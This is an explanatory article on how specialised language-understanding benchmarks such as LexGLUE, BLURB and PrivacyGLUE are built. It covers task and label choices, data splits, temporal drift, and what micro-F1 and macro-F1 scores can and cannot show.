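# Language-understanding benchmarks for specialised domains: how they are built and what their leaderboards can show

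## What a domain benchmark is and how a model gets a score on it

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of labelled texts with a fixed rule for scoring a model's answers. A domain benchmark draws its texts from one specialised field, such as law, biomedicine or the privacy policies of websites. It usually contains several tasks and combines a model's scores on them into an aggregate score, which determines the model's rank. Researchers built most of these benchmarks for encoder models, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier and do not write text. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. The design of the benchmarks goes back to GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which dates from the same year, and many of them have "GLUE" in their names.

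### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tasks on English sentences, drawn from datasets that researchers already used. One task is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and another is to identify pairs of Quora questions that mean the same thing. Four are inference tasks, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets range from 634 examples to 393,000. The small ones are deliberate, because a model trained from scratch can learn little from 634 examples, so the benchmark favours models that have already learned some English. To enter, a research group runs its model on the test texts and uploads the answers to a website, which ranks the model by its unweighted average over the nine tasks. For some tasks, the organisers have never published the correct answers.

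Scores on GLUE rose quickly, from 63.7 for a baseline with almost no pretraining to 80.2 for BERT, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) recount in *SuperGLUE*. By early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special expertise. The team responded by building SuperGLUE, which keeps GLUE's design and its two hardest tasks and adds six others chosen from about 30 proposals submitted through an open call. They rejected proposals that were too easy for a BERT baseline or too hard for people without long training. Every task counts equally in the average because the team knew of no fair way to weight them. When SuperGLUE launched, people outscored the best model by nearly 20 points. In early January 2021 a Microsoft model and a Google model both passed the human score, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass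 human performance*. Both benchmarks remain in use, though often for a narrower purpose. For example, *PEFT-Bench* (2025) uses eight datasets from GLUE and seven from SuperGLUE to compare fine-tuning methods.

### Why specialised fields built their own

Wang and colleagues limited SuperGLUE to tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve. They excluded tasks that require specialist knowledge, such as those involving medical notes or scientific papers, so a high SuperGLUE score was no evidence either way about how well a model handled contracts or clinical trials. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for law, kept most of SuperGLUE's selection criteria but reversed this one, preferring datasets that require legal expertise.

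The case for a separate benchmark starts with the language. In law, an "executed" contract is one that its signatories have signed and that is in effect, and a "party" is a legal entity. Other terms, such as "promissory estoppel" and "novation", rarely appear in general text, and legal sentences are long and have unusual word order. A model trained on Wikipedia and novels has presumably seen "executed" and "party" mostly in their everyday senses. Biomedical text poses a more basic problem, because many of its words are missing from the model's vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary contains about 30,000 words and word fragments, and the model splits any other word into pieces. Gu, Tinn and colleagues found in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021) that BERT splits "naloxone", a common drug name, into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven,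 and that most of these pieces have no biomedical meaning.

People can disagree about whether a field is distinct enough to need its own benchmark. Shankar, Waldis and colleagues (2023) argue in *PrivacyGLUE* that privacy policies form a domain of their own, even though they look like legal texts. They fed BERT equal amounts of Wikipedia, European legislation and company privacy policies, projected its numerical representations of the texts onto a plane and saw three separate clusters. The plot shows that the three kinds of text differ in wording, but it is fairly weak evidence for a separate domain because legislation is only one kind of legal text. The online contracts in LexGLUE might well lie closer to privacy policies than statutes do.

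### From a sentence to a score

One of LexGLUE's tasks, UNFAIR-ToS, concerns terms of service, the contracts that people accept when they join an online platform. The data come from *CLAUDETTE* (2018), for which Lippi, Palka and colleagues collected 50 of these contracts and marked eight types of clause that may be unfair to consumers. Under a 1993 EU directive, a term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and it tilts their rights and obligations significantly against the consumer, contrary to good faith.

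A sentence in the terms of use of the dating app Tinder says that users agree to the terms "by creating a tinder account or by using the tinder imessage app". It is labelled "contract by using", which covers clauses that bind consumers merely because they use the service. Lippi and colleagues marked all such clauses as potentially rather than clearly unfair, because the EU's Court of Justice had never ruled on one. The label therefore means there is a well-founded legal suspicion that the clause is unfair, which a court might still reject.

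Getting from this sentence to a score starts with a released model, meaning a pretrained model that anyone can download. Pretraining needs no labels because it hides some of the words in a large body of text and trains the model to restore them. For BERT, according to Gu and colleagues, the procedure selects 15% of the word pieces and blanks out most of them. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books. Legal-BERT, a model of the same size, was pretrained on legislation, court cases and contracts instead, which is an example of domain-specific pretraining.

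BERT splits the Tinder sentence into word pieces and puts a special marker in front of them. Twelve layers of computation then give every piece a list of 768 numbers that depends on all the other pieces. Chalkidis and colleagues use the list that belongs to the opening marker, call it h, as a summary of the whole sentence. On top of the encoder they place a classification layer with one output for each of the eight clause types. An output multiplies the numbers in h by its own weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

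p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

This new layer has only 8 × 769 = 6,152 adjustable numbers, compared with 110 million in BERT, and its outputs are meaningless before training.

Fine-tuning trains the model to make these probabilities match the labels. The Tinder sentence is one of the 5,532 sentences in the training set, where it is labelled 1 for "contract by using" and 0 for the other seven types. The training program computes a penalty of −ln p for the type that applies and −ln(1 − p) for each type that does not. Suppose the untrained layer puts all eight probabilities at 0.5. The penalty is then 0.69 for each type and about 5.5 for the sentence. If the model later gives 0.95 to the right type and 0.02 to each of the others, the total falls to about 0.2. After every batch of eight sentences, the program adjusts the weights of both the new layer and the encoder to lower the penalty, which makes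 roughly 690 adjustments per pass through the training set. LexGLUE allowed up to 20 passes.

A model trained for too long can end up memorising its examples, so the team used a second set of 2,275 sentences, the development set, to decide when to stop. They also ran the training five times with different seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the data) and kept the run with the best development score. These choices favour a model that happens to suit those 2,275 sentences, so the development score is likely to overstate how well it does on new ones. The reported score comes from a third set, the 1,607 test sentences, which should play no part in training or in any choice.

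For each test sentence, the model computes a probability for each of the eight types, and every type whose probability is above a cut-off, usually 0.5, counts as predicted. The scoring program compares the predictions with the labels and computes F1, which drops when the model misses labels or adds wrong ones. BERT scores 95.6 if the program pools all classes (micro-F1) and 81.3 if it averages the classes' separate scores (macro-F1). Legal-BERT scores 96.0 and 83.0.

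The same procedure then starts again from the released model for each of LexGLUE's other six tasks. The unweighted mean of the seven micro-F1 scores is 77.8 for BERT and 79.8 for Legal-BERT. Each entry in the ranking therefore represents seven models fine-tuned from the same released model, and its aggregate score depends on both that model and the training recipe. The recipe has changed little since. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still describes fine-tuning separately for each GLUE task and testing the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that scores best on the development data.

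Unlike GLUE, LexGLUE lets anyone compute a test score without a submission server, because Chalkidis and colleagues released all the datasets along with their code. This makes results easy to reproduce, but only a research group's own discipline stops it from using the test set to make choices about its model.

### Types of task

The classification layer changes with the form of the answer. Four forms cover most of the tasks in domain benchmarks:

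- In a multi-class task every text has exactly one right label. LexGLUE's LEDGAR task sorts contract paragraphs into 100 topics, such as severability, and the topic with the highest probability wins.
- In a multi-label task a text may carry several labels or none, as in UNFAIR-ToS, where 95.5% of the sentences carry none.
- In a multiple-choice task the model scores each candidate answer against the same passage. LexGLUE's CaseHOLD task removes the summary of a cited ruling from a US court decision and offers five candidates to fill the gap.
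- In a token-labelling task every word piece gets its own label, for instance to mark where the name of a disease begins and ends in a medical abstract.

A few tasks take other forms. In PolicyQA, part of PrivacyGLUE, the model identifies the first and last word of the answer to a question about a privacy policy. BLURB, the biomedical benchmark of Gu and colleagues, has one task in which the model rates the similarity of two sentences.

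The form of a task depends more on the benchmark's makers than on the texts. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, recasts the terms-of-service data in *unfair_tos* as a multi-class task with nine categories, the ninth being "Other", so each clause can have only one answer. Such decisions can change scores a lot. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, tests prescribing in two ways. Models had an F1 score of 32.7 when they had to write the prescription themselves and an accuracy of 90.6% when they had to recognise the right decision. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is far too large to come from the measures alone.

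### The main benchmarks and what their makers want from them

Biomedicine was the first of these domains to get a benchmark. Peng, Yan and Lu (2019) introduced BLUE in *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, with ten datasets from research papers and clinical notes. Gu and colleagues objected to mixing the two because they had seen models pretrained on clinical notes do poorly on research papers. Their benchmark, BLURB, leaves out the notes and adds question answering. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced a similar benchmark for Chinese biomedical text in *CBLUE*, with eight tasks according to *Building Chinese Biomedical Language Models via Multi-Level Text Discrimination* (2021). For finance, *A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)* (2024) reports that the creators of FLUE published it together with their own finance model. A successor, FLARE,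 introduced in *PIXIU* (2023), adds stock movement prediction.

Privacy policies have two benchmarks, PrivacyGLUE and the slightly older PLUE, by Chi, Ahmad and colleagues (2022). Each draws on six source datasets, five of which they share. PrivacyGLUE has seven tasks to PLUE's six because it counts the two halves of one dataset separately, so the numbers of tasks in the table below depend partly on how each benchmark counts them. In law, *LEXTREME*, by Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, extended LexGLUE's approach to 24 languages.

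| Benchmark | Year | Field | Tasks | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | 2019 | biomedical papers and clinical notes | 5 (10 datasets) | mostly F1 |
| BLURB | 2021 | biomedical papers | 6 types (13 datasets) | F1; accuracy for questions; correlation for sentence similarity |
| CBLUE | 2021 | Chinese biomedical text | 8 | F1 or accuracy, by task |
| LexGLUE | 2021 | law, English | 7 | micro-F1 and macro-F1 |
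| FLUE | 2022 | finance | 5 | differs by task |
| PLUE | 2022 | privacy policies | 6 | F1, with exact match on some tasks |
| PrivacyGLUE | 2023 | privacy policies | 7 | micro-F1 and macro-F1; F1 and exact match for PolicyQA |
| LEXTREME | 2023 | law, 24 languages | 18 (11 datasets) | two aggregate scores, by dataset and by language |
| LingLanMedBench | 2026 | traditional Chinese medicine | 13 | F1 or accuracy, by task |

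Unlike the benchmarks in the other rows, LingLanMedBench in the last row is for prompted models, which are general large language models that get the task as an instruction and no fine-tuning. *MTCMB* (2025), also on traditional Chinese medicine, is for prompted models too, and its language-understanding part includes extracting symptoms and diagnoses from 100 real cases. Because the models answer in free text, MTCMB scores even this task by how closely the answer resembles a reference text, whereas BLURB would check each extracted name. Meanwhile, *skLEP* (2025) applies GLUE's format to Slovak, *COLE* (2025) to French and *ltzGLUE* (2026) to Luxembourgish.

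The most modest aim of benchmark makers is to compare models fairly. Gu and colleagues say that earlier papers on biomedical models each picked their own test tasks, which made it hard to tell whose pretraining worked better. BLURB tests all the models on the same tasks. Shankar and colleagues go further and want to help practitioners choose a model for applications that deal with privacy policies. Chi and colleagues chose tasks that could spare people from reading a whole policy. Niklaus and colleagues criticise GLUE for using linguistic exercises with no direct application in mind, and want benchmarks to be as close as possible to real use.

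Chalkidis and colleagues list the most aims. They want to encourage single models that can handle many legal tasks, and they simplified several of the datasets to make the subject easier for newcomers. They also hope LexGLUE will bring open evaluation to the legal technology industry, where they saw many press releases about high-performing systems but almost no independent tests. The last two aims are in tension, since simplifying a task for beginners makes it a less convincing test of a commercial product. They call the word "understanding" debatable and use it by convention for systems that analyse text rather than generate it.

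Comparing models requires only that they all be tested under the same conditions. Evaluating a product, or choosing one for a law firm, also requires tasks that represent the work. Raji, Denton and colleagues (2021) observe in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the creators of GLUE and SuperGLUE presented success on their particular tasks as progress towards general language understanding. People may similarly take success on a benchmark of seven legal datasets as progress in law generally. That inference looks doubtful for at least one of the seven, because, as the legal scholars of the research project COHUBICOL point out, lawyers are not given a set of candidate holdings to choose from except in an examination.

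## Choosing tasks, labels and data splits

Researchers who build domain benchmarks rarely create new tasks. They choose from datasets that others have published, usually simplify the labels, and divide each dataset into training, development and test sets. These choices are made before anyone trains a model, and they limit what a score can show about skill in law or medicine.

### Written selection criteria

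For LexGLUE, Chalkidis and colleagues wanted English datasets with tasks that matter to legal practitioners and that the best models had not yet mastered. The data had to be public and documented in a published article. They also excluded very small datasets, such as those with fewer than 5,000 documents, because scores on small test sets are unstable and because the simple models that newcomers might try tend to do badly with little training data.

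Chi and colleagues name five principles for PLUE. The tasks had to be useful to people who deal with privacy policies, be difficult, and cover words, sentences and paragraphs. The licences had to let others redistribute the data for research. Fine-tuning on any task should take at most ten hours on a single mid-range graphics card.

For PrivacyGLUE, Shankar and colleagues asked European and American privacy experts what non-experts find hard about privacy policies. They concluded that three types of task address these difficulties, namely classifying passages, labelling words and answering questions. They then searched for public datasets of these types with at least about 1,000 examples, preferring those from peer-reviewed studies. One reviewer of the manuscript complained that it described the datasets at length when readers would rather know why the team had chosen them. The published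 version gives the selection criteria but not the experts' answers, so readers can't easily judge how well the tasks fit the difficulties.

BLURB has the simplest rule for choosing datasets. Gu and colleagues took public datasets based on PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, and prioritised those already used in recent work on biomedical language models. This makes new results easy to compare with old ones, but it also carries over any arbitrary choices in that earlier work.

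| Benchmark | Preferred tasks | Limit on size or cost | What the criteria rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexGLUE | meaningful to legal practitioners, preferably requiring legal expertise | at least about 5,000 documents | other languages; proprietary or poorly documented data |
| PLUE | useful to readers of privacy policies, at several levels of text | at most ten hours of training on one graphics card | data without a suitable licence; tasks that need heavy computation |
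| PrivacyGLUE | classifying passages, labelling words, answering questions | at least about 1,000 examples | other types of task, such as summarising a policy |
| BLURB | those in recent papers on biomedical models | none | clinical notes; questions that call for a list or a summary |

Minimum dataset sizes differ widely between benchmarks, and the teams apply them loosely. BLURB includes BIOSSES, a sentence-similarity task with only 100 sentence pairs, and BioASQ, which has 885 questions. Both would be too small for PrivacyGLUE. LexGLUE includes UNFAIR-ToS, which consists of 50 contracts and meets the benchmark's minimum only if every sentence counts as a document.

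Niklaus and colleagues were more systematic when they built LEXTREME. They searched the proceedings of several conferences from 2010 to 2022 for legal keywords and found 108 potentially relevant papers, which three authors checked against nine written criteria. They kept eleven datasets. Among other things, the criteria excluded patents, languages from outside Europe and labels generated by a machine-learning system. Other researchers could repeat this search and dispute individual decisions. That is harder for the four benchmarks in the table, because their makers mostly do not list the datasets they rejected, although LexGLUE's paper discusses a few in an appendix.

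### How BLURB changed BLUE

Peng and colleagues built BLUE from ten datasets that the field already used in shared tasks, which are competitions where several groups work on the same data. When Gu and colleagues built BLURB, they left out the four that contain clinical notes, kept the six that come from PubMed, and added seven more. Three of the new datasets involve finding the names of diseases, genes or other biological entities. Of the other four, one covers the elements of clinical trials, one covers links between genes and diseases, and two cover question answering.

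Gu and colleagues also restored texts that Peng and colleagues had removed. HoC, a dataset of research abstracts, has labels for ten "hallmarks of cancer", the abilities that cells acquire as they become cancerous. BLUE leaves out 272 abstracts that discuss none of the ten. Gu and colleagues put them back, so a model must also recognise when no label applies. They also restored 90 drug-interaction files that some earlier teams had thought unhelpful for training.

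Dropping datasets from a benchmark can change which model ranks higher. Peng and colleagues pretrained one BERT model on PubMed abstracts and another of the same size on abstracts and clinical notes. The model trained on both leads by an average of 0.1 points over BLUE's ten datasets but trails by 0.7 on the six that BLURB kept.

### The seven LexGLUE tasks and their labels

| Task | Text | Training / development / test examples | Possible labels | Source of the labels |
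|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | facts of a human-rights case | 9,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 10 articles | the court's findings of violations |
| ECtHR B | the same facts | 9,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 10 articles | the violations that applicants alleged |
| SCOTUS | opinion of the US Supreme Court | 5,000 / 1,400 / 1,400 | 14 issue areas | the Supreme Court Database, a research resource |
| EUR-LEX | EU law | 55,000 / 5,000 / 5,000 | 100 topics | the EU's Publications Office |
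| LEDGAR | paragraph of a contract | 60,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 100 topics | automatic extraction from company filings |
| UNFAIR-ToS | sentence from terms of service | 5,532 / 2,275 / 1,607 | 8 types of clause | researchers who read the contracts |
| CaseHOLD | excerpt from a US court decision | 45,000 / 3,900 / 3,900 | 5 candidate answers | the wording of the decision itself |

Most of these labels are by-products of official work. The Publications Office indexes EU laws so that people can find them, and the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) has to rule on each complaint anyway, so LexGLUE has 55,000 labelled laws without anyone paying lawyers to label them. Chalkidis and colleagues expect such labels to be highly reliable but acknowledge that they cannot measure this, because no second group of experts has labelled the same texts. For the same reason, there is no human score to compare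 with the models' scores.

Labels in biomedicine vary more in quality. Gu and colleagues report that crowd workers labelled the training and development sets of BLURB's dataset on clinical trials, while people with medical training labelled the test set. In the dataset on genes and diseases, a negative example is a gene and a disease that appear in the same sentence but have no link recorded for that sentence in an archive of known associations. Some of these negatives could be real associations that the archive missed.

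The two ECtHR tasks look almost identical, but predicting which violations an applicant alleges is easier than predicting which violations the court finds. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), who introduced the dataset with the alleged violations in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, explain that the facts alone are usually enough to predict what an applicant will allege. For example, if the facts include a beating by police officers after an arrest, an allegation under Article 3, which prohibits torture, is easy to foresee. Whether the court will find a violation depends heavily on earlier cases, which the model is not given.

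They also call predicting rulings from the facts alone an over-simplification. The court considers only the articles that the applicant invokes, so a model without this information must predict both the complaint and its outcome. ECtHR A nevertheless uses this setup. BERT's micro-F1 is 71.2 on ECtHR A and 79.7 on ECtHR B, which fits the view that rulings are harder to predict.

### Smaller label sets

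LexGLUE's label sets are much smaller than the ones lawyers and librarians use. The European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols have 66 articles by Chalkidis and colleagues' count, but many cannot be violated because they deal with matters such as the election of judges. The paper that introduced the dataset counts 40 that can be violated. LexGLUE keeps ten, on the grounds that the others are procedural or rarely come up. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, instead use 14 articles for rulings and 17 for allegations. Cases that concern only a rare article remain in LexGLUE without that label, so 1.6% of the cases in ECtHR B are labelled as having no alleged violation, although every real case has at least one.

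LexGLUE reduces the EUR-LEX label set mostly by grouping. The Publications Office labels laws with concepts from EuroVoc, a thesaurus with more than 7,000 entries on eight levels. *MultiEURLEX* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2021) provides simpler label sets by replacing each concept with a broader one above it. The label "fruit" becomes "plant product" at the second level and "agri-foodstuffs" at the first. The second level has 127 concepts, and LexGLUE uses the 100 most frequent. Simplifying the labels makes sense because only 4,591 of the 7,390 original concepts occur in the 65,000 laws. Of those, 371 never occur in the training set, so fine-tuning cannot teach a model to predict them.

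The original LEDGAR dataset has about 850,000 contract paragraphs in 12,500 categories, and LexGLUE uses 80,000 paragraphs from the 100 most frequent categories. This selection keeps common provisions such as severability but probably drops the unusual clauses that a lawyer might most want to notice.

The number of labels greatly affects scores. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, fine-tuned a small version of Legal-BERT on the same EU laws with two label sets. The model's macro-F1 was 64.4 with 20 broad topics and 40.4 with 100 narrower ones, so neither score alone measures how well it classifies EU law.

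One of BLURB's name-finding tasks also simplifies its labels, merging proteins, DNA, RNA, cell lines and cell types into a single category because some of the distinctions mean little in practice. Two benchmarks can simplify the same data differently. PLUE and PrivacyGLUE both use OPP-115, a set of 115 website privacy policies in which experts marked what each passage says about the use of data. The model assigns sentences to ten categories in PLUE and paragraphs to twelve in PrivacyGLUE, so a score on OPP-115 is ambiguous unless the benchmark is named.

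### CUAD and the retrieval tasks

The best-known dataset that LexGLUE left out is CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021). It contains 510 commercial contracts in which law students marked 13,101 clauses in 41 categories, such as the governing law or limits on transferring the contract. The students had 70 to 100 hours of training and more than 100 pages of rules, and three other annotators verified each annotation. The team values this work at over $2 million, based on a rate of $500 an hour, which helps explain why benchmark makers prefer labels that already exist.

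The task is close to what junior lawyers do. Given a contract and a category, the model has to mark the relevant words, which on average make up only about 0.25% of the contract. Chalkidis and colleagues tried to adapt the task for LexGLUE. They removed all question-paragraph pairs that had no answer, which were the majority, and all answers longer than 128 words. Even so, none of their models got any answer exactly right. Their token F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, was only about 10 to 20%, with Legal-BERT slightly ahead.

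The team inspected the data and found that the annotators had been inconsistent about where an answer begins and ends. For the category "Parties", some annotations give just a company's name and others a whole phrase, such as "together, Blackwell and Munksgaard shall be referred to as 'the Publishers'". A lawyer would accept "Blackwell and Munksgaard" as a model's answer here, but it has only 3 of the annotation's 11 words, so its token F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 11), or 43%. Other annotations mark a role such as "Franchisee" instead of a name, or a blank where the company had removed the name before publication.

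Hendrycks and colleagues use a more lenient measure. An answer counts as correct if the words it shares with the annotation make up at least half of all the distinct words in the two together. They then set the model's confidence threshold so that it finds 80% of the relevant clauses, and report the percentage of its suggestions that are right. BERT scores 8.2%, which means that a lawyer would read about eleven irrelevant passages for every relevant one. RoBERTa, a model of similar size with more pretraining, reaches 31.1%, or about two irrelevant passages for each relevant one. The measure separates the models well, but it does not solve the problem of inconsistent boundaries, since "Blackwell and Munksgaard" would still fail with 3 words out of 11.

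Researchers still disagree about the quality of CUAD. *ContractEval* (2025), a benchmark for prompted models, uses it and praises both its annotations and how closely it resembles real contract review. This praise can be reconciled with LexGLUE's objection, because careful annotators can find the right clause every time and still differ on how much of it to mark, which lowers a model's score on a metric that compares words. The objection is reasonable for a benchmark that scores every task with F1, but it is a weak reason to think the task itself is unsuitable. The two contract tasks that LexGLUE kept, LEDGAR and UNFAIR-ToS, do not require a model to search a contract.

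The team also left out retrieval, where a system has to find the relevant past cases or regulations in a large collection. They call these tasks crucial in real life but thought they would put off newcomers, because retrieval means processing several long documents at once, usually needs its own model design and has its own metrics. Niklaus and colleagues excluded retrieval from LEXTREME because it is complex to evaluate. Gu and colleagues similarly limited BLURB's question answering to questions with answers such as yes or no, since lists and summaries need extra engineering. The benchmarks in both law and biomedicine therefore consist of tasks that are easy to score, mostly choosing from a short list of labels for a text that someone else has already found.

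### Tasks that share documents

LexGLUE's average over seven tasks rests on fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence, because ECtHR A and B use the same cases (about 11,000), the same data split and the same facts as input. Their labels also overlap, since the court can only find a violation that an applicant has alleged. A model that happens to suit the 1,000 test cases therefore benefits on both tasks, which make up two sevenths of the average. RoBERTa, for instance, has the lowest micro-F1 and macro-F1 of the seven encoder models on both tasks.

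The overlap is greater in PrivacyGLUE. OPP-115 is one of its tasks, and two others draw on the same policies. PI-Extract, in which the model marks the personal data that a company collects or shares, uses 30 of them, and PolicyQA takes its questions and answers from the OPP-115 annotations. Two more tasks come from PolicyIE, a set of 31 policies, so five of the seven tasks use at most 146 privacy policies in total. PLUE shares most of its source datasets with PrivacyGLUE, so a model's scores on the two benchmarks are not independent evidence of its ability.

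In biomedicine, two of BLURB's tasks similarly involve finding chemicals and diseases in the same 1,500 abstracts. There are good reasons to reuse documents, since labelling is expensive and one text can be used for several different questions. But the number of tasks then overstates how broadly a benchmark covers its field. Sharing can also cause trouble for anyone who trains a single model on all tasks together, because a policy from one task's training set might appear in another's test set unless the makers have coordinated the splits.

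### Chronological splits and drift

The simplest way to split a dataset is at random. Six of LexGLUE's seven tasks instead use a chronological split, in which the test documents are later than the training documents. The seventh, CaseHOLD, lacks the dates needed for this. A chronological split is closer to how people would use the model, since they would apply it to laws and cases written after it was trained.

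Random and chronological splits can produce very different scores. In *MultiEURLEX*, Chalkidis and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label laws using all 7,390 EuroVoc concepts. For each law, they took as many of the model's most confident labels as the law actually has and measured the percentage that were correct. The model scored 74.7 on the development set and 74.0 on the test set with a random split, but 58.7 and 48.4 with a chronological one. They attribute the difference to drift, meaning changes over the years in how often topics appear and how laws are worded.

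The two test sets contain different laws, which weakens their comparison because recent laws may be harder to classify. A random split may also be too easy because it is likely to put near-copies of laws in both the training and test sets, a problem that has little to do with drift. For example, the dataset includes a June 2001 regulation fixing export refunds for sugar, and the EU repeatedly issued regulations of this kind with new figures.

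Santosh and colleagues provide better evidence that time matters. They compared models trained on equal amounts of older and more recent data, and the recent data tended to give better results on the later test documents. Because the test documents are the same, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The authors also found that vocabulary shifts even among documents with the same label, so drift is not only a change in how often each topic occurs.

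How much drift costs depends on the field. Chalkidis and Søgaard compared the two kinds of split for EU laws, UK laws and biomedical articles:

| Documents | Number of labels | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | 20 | 76.5 | 64.4 |
| EU laws | 100 | 49.8 | 40.4 |
| UK laws | 18 | 87.5 | 75.3 |
| UK laws | 69 | 45.6 | 36.6 |
| Biomedical articles | 16 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
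| Biomedical articles | 112 | 48.2 | 47.1 |

The legal scores fall by 9 to 12 points and the biomedical ones by about 1. If the drop is as small for other biomedical tasks, BLURB loses little by relying largely on splits that earlier researchers made without regard to date. The question is hard to study for clinical notes. Chalkidis and Søgaard wanted to include hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, but its makers had altered the dates to protect patients.

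Santosh and colleagues point out that an event such as Brexit or the Covid-19 pandemic may affect the documents on one side of a single chronological split much more than those on the other. They therefore also test models over many periods, training on everything up to a given year, testing on the next period, and then moving the split forward. This requires much more computation, and the single split remains in use. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025), for example, trains on EU laws up to 2010 and tests on those from 2012 to 2016.

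### Development and test scores

In LexGLUE, the development documents mostly lie between the training and test documents in time. If drift were the main influence on scores, test scores should be lower than development scores. For Legal-BERT this is often but not always the case:

| Task | Training years | Development years | Test years | Development macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
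| ECtHR A | 2001–2016 | 2016–2017 | 2017–2019 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| ECtHR B | 2001–2016 | 2016–2017 | 2017–2019 | 76.1 | 74.7 |
| SCOTUS | 1946–1982 | 1982–1991 | 1991–2016 | 72.7 | 66.5 |
| EUR-LEX | 1958–2010 | 2010–2012 | 2012–2016 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| LEDGAR | 2016–2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 2006–2016 | 2017 | 2017 | 76.9 | 83.0 |
| CaseHOLD | unknown | unknown | unknown | 76.4 | 75.3 |

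The development and test scores are not quite comparable. Chalkidis and colleagues average the development score over the three best of five runs, but report the test score for only one run. Because they chose the runs by development score, some decline on the test set is likely even without drift. The score on CaseHOLD, which has no chronological split, still falls by 1.1 points, a rough indication of the size of this effect.

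The drops on SCOTUS and EUR-LEX are much larger. All seven encoder models, not just Legal-BERT, lose between 5.7 and 8.1 points on SCOTUS and between 4.6 and 6.3 on EUR-LEX, so the test documents must be harder for these models. Drift is a plausible explanation, especially for SCOTUS, where the last training case is from 1982 and some test cases are more than 30 years newer. But the test set may also contain a harder mix of topics, or more of the rare topics that weigh heavily in macro-F1.

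A test set can differ from the development set for reasons other than time, as in UNFAIR-ToS. Both sets consist of contracts from 2017, yet all seven models score 3.2 to 6.1 points higher on the test set, evidently because its sentences are easier. The whole dataset has only 50 contracts, so a few with standard wording could be enough to cause the gap.

The split can also change how models rank, because it does not affect all their scores equally. CaseLaw-BERT, which was pretrained only on US court decisions, leads Legal-BERT by 1.3 points of macro-F1 on the SCOTUS development set but trails it by 0.6 on the test set, which contains later cases.

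## Micro-F1, macro-F1 and unbalanced labels

CaseLaw-BERT has a higher micro-F1 than Legal-BERT on the SCOTUS test set (76.6 to 76.4) but a lower macro-F1, even though each model's two scores come from the same predictions on the same 1,400 opinions. The two averages can disagree like this when some labels are much more common than others, as they are in many domain tasks. In the most unbalanced tasks, a program that has learned nothing can get a micro-F1 of about 90.

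### Precision, recall and F1

Take one class, such as the arbitration clauses in UNFAIR-ToS. A sentence that has this label and gets it from the model is a true positive (TP). A sentence that gets the label wrongly is a false positive (FP), and one that has the label but does not get it is a false negative (FN). All other sentences are true negatives. Three measures follow from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

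recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true labels that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A program that flags every sentence in the UNFAIR-ToS test set as unfair finds all the unfair ones, so its recall is 100%, but only about 11% of the sentences are unfair, so its precision is 11%. The ordinary mean of the two is about 55%, while F1 is only 19%.

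With several classes, there are two common ways to get a single number. Micro-F1 adds up the counts of all classes and applies the formula once. Macro-F1 applies the formula to each of the n classes and averages the results:

micro-F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class n) / n

A class with 500 texts has roughly 50 times as much influence on micro-F1 as a class with 10, but the two classes count equally in macro-F1.

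The LexGLUE paper (Chalkidis et al.) uses macro-F1 to take class imbalance into account, whereas the PrivacyGLUE paper (Shankar et al.) says that micro-F1 takes it into account and macro-F1 ignores it. Taking imbalance into account can mean either reflecting it, as micro-F1 does, or compensating for it, as macro-F1 does. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) quotes several papers that justify their metric simply by noting that the labels are imbalanced, and objects that they rarely explain what they mean by this or how the metric helps.

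### When micro-F1 is just accuracy

If every text has exactly one right label and the model gives exactly one, micro-F1 equals accuracy, the share of texts that the model gets right. Each wrong answer is a false positive for the class that the model chose and a false negative for the class that it should have chosen. With N texts and E errors, the totals are therefore N − E true positives, E false positives and E false negatives:

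micro-F1 = 2(N − E) / (2(N − E) + E + E) = (N − E) / N

This applies to SCOTUS and LEDGAR in LexGLUE, and to three of PrivacyGLUE's tasks. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it depends on the mix of classes in the test set, and a high value may mean only that one class is very common.

*Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)* (2024) describes a method that uses a language model's answers as input to a conventional classifier. One of its tests turns UNFAIR-ToS into a yes/no task of deciding whether a sentence is unfair, and scores it by micro-F1. The two best scores are 0.887 and 0.889. In the full dataset, 89% of the sentences are not unfair. If the test sample has the same balance, a program that always answers "not unfair" would also score about 0.89.

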